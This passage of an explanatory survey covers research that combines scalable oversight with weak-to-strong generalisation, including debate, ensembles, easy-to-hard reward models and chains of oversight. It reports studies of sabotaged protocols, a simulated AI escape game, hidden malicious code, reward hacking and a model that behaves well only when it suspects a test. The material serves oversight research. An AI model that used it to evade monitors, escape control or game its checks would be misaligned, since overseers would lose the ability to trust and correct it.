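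Many of these combinations train a model against a reward model that learned from weak labels. Leike's team had not yet studied how robust such a reward model is to this training.

### One research problem or two

*Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) argues for treating the two methods as a single research direction, since both aim to train a model well on tasks whose labels people struggle to evaluate. A technique of either kind should therefore have to beat baselines of the other kind, as well as hybrids of the two.

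They also explain why researchers had studied assistance and generalisation separately. Assistance is useless to a weak model that can't follow instructions, whereas generalisation is most interesting when the gap between the models is large. In 2023, models were only just good enough to benefit from assistance, so an experiment could have assistance or a large gap but not both. The GPT-2-level supervisors in Burns and colleagues' widest comparisons could not have used a debate transcript.

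Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose two hybrids. In one, a rater reads a model's critiques of two responses, picks the better response and states how confident they are. A reward model then trains only on the confident choices, or on all of them with a confidence loss. In the other, a person splits a task and delegates the parts to a model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the combined system. The researchers would add noise to the labels, hoping that the stronger model learns something more robust than how to simulate its teachers.

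For models that aren't trying to undermine oversight, one post recommends testing every protocol in a sandwiching experiment with held-back answers. For models that are trying to undermine it, one team would secretly modify the strong model to sabotage the protocol, and a second team would have to make the protocol work anyway. This second test may be too harsh on weak-to-strong methods that read a model's internal activity, because the first team could reshape that activity in ways a real model probably couldn't. A commenter on the post expected no weak-to-strong technique to pass it, but thought some assisted protocols would. If the commenter is right, a method that combines the two is no safer against sabotage than its assisted part.

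Radhakrishnan and colleagues also question whether supervision has to move from easy tasks to hard ones. Secure cryptography may be as difficult as AI safety research, yet people can evaluate it much better because they have worked on it for longer. A model could learn good habits from strong supervision in cryptography and carry them over to a similar field. They expect this to be easier than generalising from easy tasks to hard ones, though a model disposed to cheat could probably tell the two fields apart.

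In the first tests of combined methods, a small model again stood in for the human supervisor, but it had help before it labelled the data.

### Background knowledge for the weak supervisor

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had models judge whether proposed answers to science exam questions from the SciQ dataset were correct. The weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 7 billion. An untrained copy of the student acted as the assistant and wrote background knowledge about each question before the weak model judged an answer. In a separate test, two copies of the assistant debated the answer.

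| Help for the weak supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Background knowledge | 74.9 | 84.8 |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8 | 85.1 |
| Debate, one round | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |

Background knowledge raised the supervisor's accuracy by 7.3 points but the student's by only 2.2. Combining 11 runs added 0.3 points for the student, which could easily be chance. The student was already 15 points better than its supervisor without any help, so most of its advantage came from its own knowledge, which was also the source of the help. A comparison with labels written by the strong model alone would show whether the weak supervisor contributed anything.

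Debate made the labels slightly worse. For example, when asked directly whether organic chemistry is the study of the chemistry of hydrogen, the weak model correctly answered no, but it switched to yes after reading that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms. Sang and colleagues suspect that such a small model handled the longer text poorly, and that the debaters, which had not been trained to follow instructions, produced weak arguments.

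They also tried replacing one supervisor with many. Seventeen small GPT-2 models, each trained on a different random sample of the data, were together 2.8 points more accurate than one. Training on their combined labels raised accuracy by 1.9 points for the smallest student and 1.2 for a larger one, but did not improve the largest. The researchers suggest that the gap between the supervisors and the largest student was too wide for the supervisors to be of much use. Better labels may therefore help least when a student is far more capable than its supervisors, which is when developers most need them, although these were all small models from 2019.

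### Debate before labelling

Lang, Huang and Li had more success with debate in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argued over each question for three turns. A 7-billion-parameter model learned from the questions, transcripts and true labels, then labelled new questions for the larger model. In the full version, the researchers trained four weak models, each on transcripts of different debates, and averaged their predictions.

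The table separates the parts of the method and shows PGR on four tasks: SciQ, two sets of reading questions (BoolQ and CosmosQA) and AnthropicHH (human preferences between chatbot responses).

| Source of the weak labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| One model with debate | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Four models sharing the same debates | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
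| Four models with different debates | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The full method raised average PGR by 0.28. Debate with a single weak model accounted for 0.05 of this, and averaging four models that saw the same debates added 0.04. The remaining 0.19 came from giving each model different debates. One transcript may omit the decisive fact or contain a persuasive mistake, but four different transcripts are less likely to all have the same flaw. No comparison used several weak models without debate, so it isn't clear how much of the gain could have come from other sources of variety.

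The PGR figures also make small differences in accuracy look large. On SciQ, the weak model scored 90.0% and the strong ceiling was 93.4%, so the rise in PGR from 0.44 to 0.76 is an increase in accuracy from 91.5% to 92.6%. On AnthropicHH, a PGR of 0.70 means very little, because the weak model scored 48.8% and the ceiling was 50.8% on a task where guessing should score about 50%.

The results for debate probably differ because the weak models did. Lang, Huang and Li used a larger weak model and trained it with true labels to make use of transcripts, while Sang and colleagues only prompted theirs. For tasks beyond human judgement, that training would have to use other tasks. Accuracy fell when debates ran past three turns, because the debaters handled long transcripts poorly.

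In both experiments, the debaters argued without being rewarded for winning. Debate may be more useful when the judge's verdicts also train the model. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave judges nearly all the benefit of a debate, but they left open how useful debate is during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares training with one, two and three turns of debate. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, each added turn kept the verdicts more reliable as training went on and made the trained model more accurate on validation problems. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a third turn made no difference because the verdicts were already staying reliable. A model adapts to its judge during training, so a reply that adds nothing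 in a one-off evaluation may still prevent reward hacking as training continues.

### From easy problems to hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu et al., 2024) assumes that people can supervise easy tasks reliably but can't supervise hard tasks at all. The researchers used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. The models saw solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, but only the questions at levels 4 and 5. The researchers trained a reward model on the easy problems to judge each step of a solution, then used it to score solutions to the hard ones. They expected the ability to judge solutions to transfer to hard problems better than the ability to produce them, since each step of a hard solution can be checked separately.

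The next table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 test problems after different kinds of training.

| Training | Levels 1–3 (%) | Levels 4–5 (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

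The best result slightly exceeds the previous record of 33.0% for such a model, which came from training on all levels. But most of the gain over fine-tuning came from ordinary reinforcement learning on easy problems, and most of the gain was on easy test problems. Judging by the percentages, about 260 of the test problems were hard, and the model solved only three more of them than after fine-tuning. With a different training algorithm, the reward model led to exactly the same scores without any hard problems in training. When the researchers added the hard problems, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell to 10.7%.

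With a different set of training solutions, the model solved about seven more hard problems than after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone accounted for five of them.

The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% when the reward model helped choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem, compared with 46.0% for a majority vote over 256. The advantage over voting was greater on harder problems. Results were similar in programming, where a reward model trained only on introductory exercises picked one of 16 programs for each interview-level problem. Of its choices, 10.7% passed every test, compared with 6.0% of the generating model's usual single answers. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of the problems, so the reward model still missed many correct ones.

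These results support using supervision from easy tasks to select among answers more strongly than using it to train on hard tasks. A model trained against a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, while selection is affected only by mistakes on the answers already sampled. Mathematics also suits the method because hard solutions reuse many of the steps found in easy ones. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, supervision on easy puzzles did not help with the hardest ones.

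### Chains of oversight

If a supervisor can oversee only a slightly stronger model, developers could use a chain in which people supervise one model, that model supervises a stronger one, and so on. Sang and colleagues propose switching to such a chain once people can no longer contribute even with help. Bootstrapping in chess is a small working example.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often chains would succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each role, as chess players do for their play. The chance that the Guard wins is:

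P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

G and H are the two ratings. Equal ratings give even odds, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In their theory, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays perfectly.

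The four games gave quite different results:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer. More capable models were better in both roles, but detection improved faster than deception.
- In debate, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at winning.
- In a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company, the monitor improved with general ability and the escaping AI did not.
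- In a coding game, Houdini hid a malicious function in a program. Here Houdini improved faster than the Guard, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden function that worked. They were no better at disguising it.

For a target model 400 points above the original overseer, the estimated success rate with the best number of steps was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the coding game and 9.4% in the escape game. Debate's rate is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

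A chain works only if every step does, so small failure rates add up. If each step fails 2% of the time, independently of the others, ten steps all succeed with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chain fails about 18% of the time. For the chain to fail only 2% of the time, each step could fail only about 0.2% of the time.

Adding steps creates more chances to fail but narrows the ability gap at each step. Which effect is larger depends on whether the game favours the overseer. The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a target 400 points above the first overseer, assuming that Guard and Houdini ratings both rise point for point with general ability. In the even game, a Guard and a Houdini of the same general ability have equal chances of winning. In the favourable game, the Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of the same general ability.

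| Steps | Gap per step | Even game: each step (%) | Even game: whole chain (%) | Favourable game: each step (%) | Favourable game: whole chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 76.0 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 36.0 | 1.7 | 84.9 | 52.0 |

In the even game, one large step is best, although it usually fails. In the favourable game, two steps are better than one or four. If the game favours the overseer very strongly, the best number of steps grows with the total gap, to about nine for a gap of 1,500 points. Breaking up a gap therefore can't help if the protocol gives the overseer no advantage over an equally capable opponent. Developers would have to find a favourable protocol before choosing the number of steps.

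The researchers played only single steps and calculated the rest. In a real chain, a slightly flawed overseer could pass its flaw on to the next model, and the flaw might then grow or fade. The Houdinis were also ordinary models following instructions to deceive, so the results may understate what a model trained to deceive could do. The percentages are best read as a comparison between games, not as forecasts.

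### Alternating competence and values

Kim and colleagues propose a chain that also corrects each model's values before it supervises the next. They start from a series of increasingly capable models and a matching series of tasks in one field, such as arithmetic, then calculus, then a famous theorem. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the next model to be more competent, using correct answers where they exist and answers from the previous round where they don't.
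2. Observe the new model in a controlled setting or provoke it into harmful behaviour, then work out with people and earlier models what it should have done.
3. Train it on these safer responses.
4. Measure the result and choose how large the next jump in difficulty should be.

The jumps would start small, while the labels are poor, and widen as the models improve. Kim and colleagues also want labels from several models and groups of people, so that no single source's bias dominates. Alternating is meant to find dangerous behaviour while a model is still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

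They describe the framework as conceptual, and their experiments cover only parts of it. They intended the reversed labels and the debates between unequal models to show why gaps should be moderate. They also report preliminary signs that labels from several sources reduce noise and bias. None of these experiments tests whether repeated rounds keep a model's values intact as it becomes more capable.

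The second step is the hardest to carry out because it relies on people and weaker models to recognise harmful behaviour in a stronger model, which is the problem the framework is meant to solve. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would pass every round. The plan to widen the jumps also depends on the overseer's advantage growing over time. Engels and colleagues found that it grew in three of their games but shrank in the coding game.

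### What developers use in training

Developers already mix human and model supervision for work that can't be checked mechanically, such as creative writing or experimental design. According to Elasky and colleagues, training in these areas relies substantially on expert labels, ratings by language models, or both. Human labels are expensive, and developers usually collect them in advance, so they describe an older version of the model than the one being trained. Model ratings are quick but easier to exploit, and developers trying to fix them often bring experts back to write rubrics and select data.

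DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier first learned from mathematicians' ratings, is a well-documented example of combining human supervision with self-enhancement, but the verifier is about as capable as the model it checks. There is much less public evidence for the combination that Leike put first, in which a strong reward model generalises from assisted human labels. The closest test on a production model, Anthropic's inconclusive weak-to-strong trial on Claude Sonnet 4, used no assisted labels.
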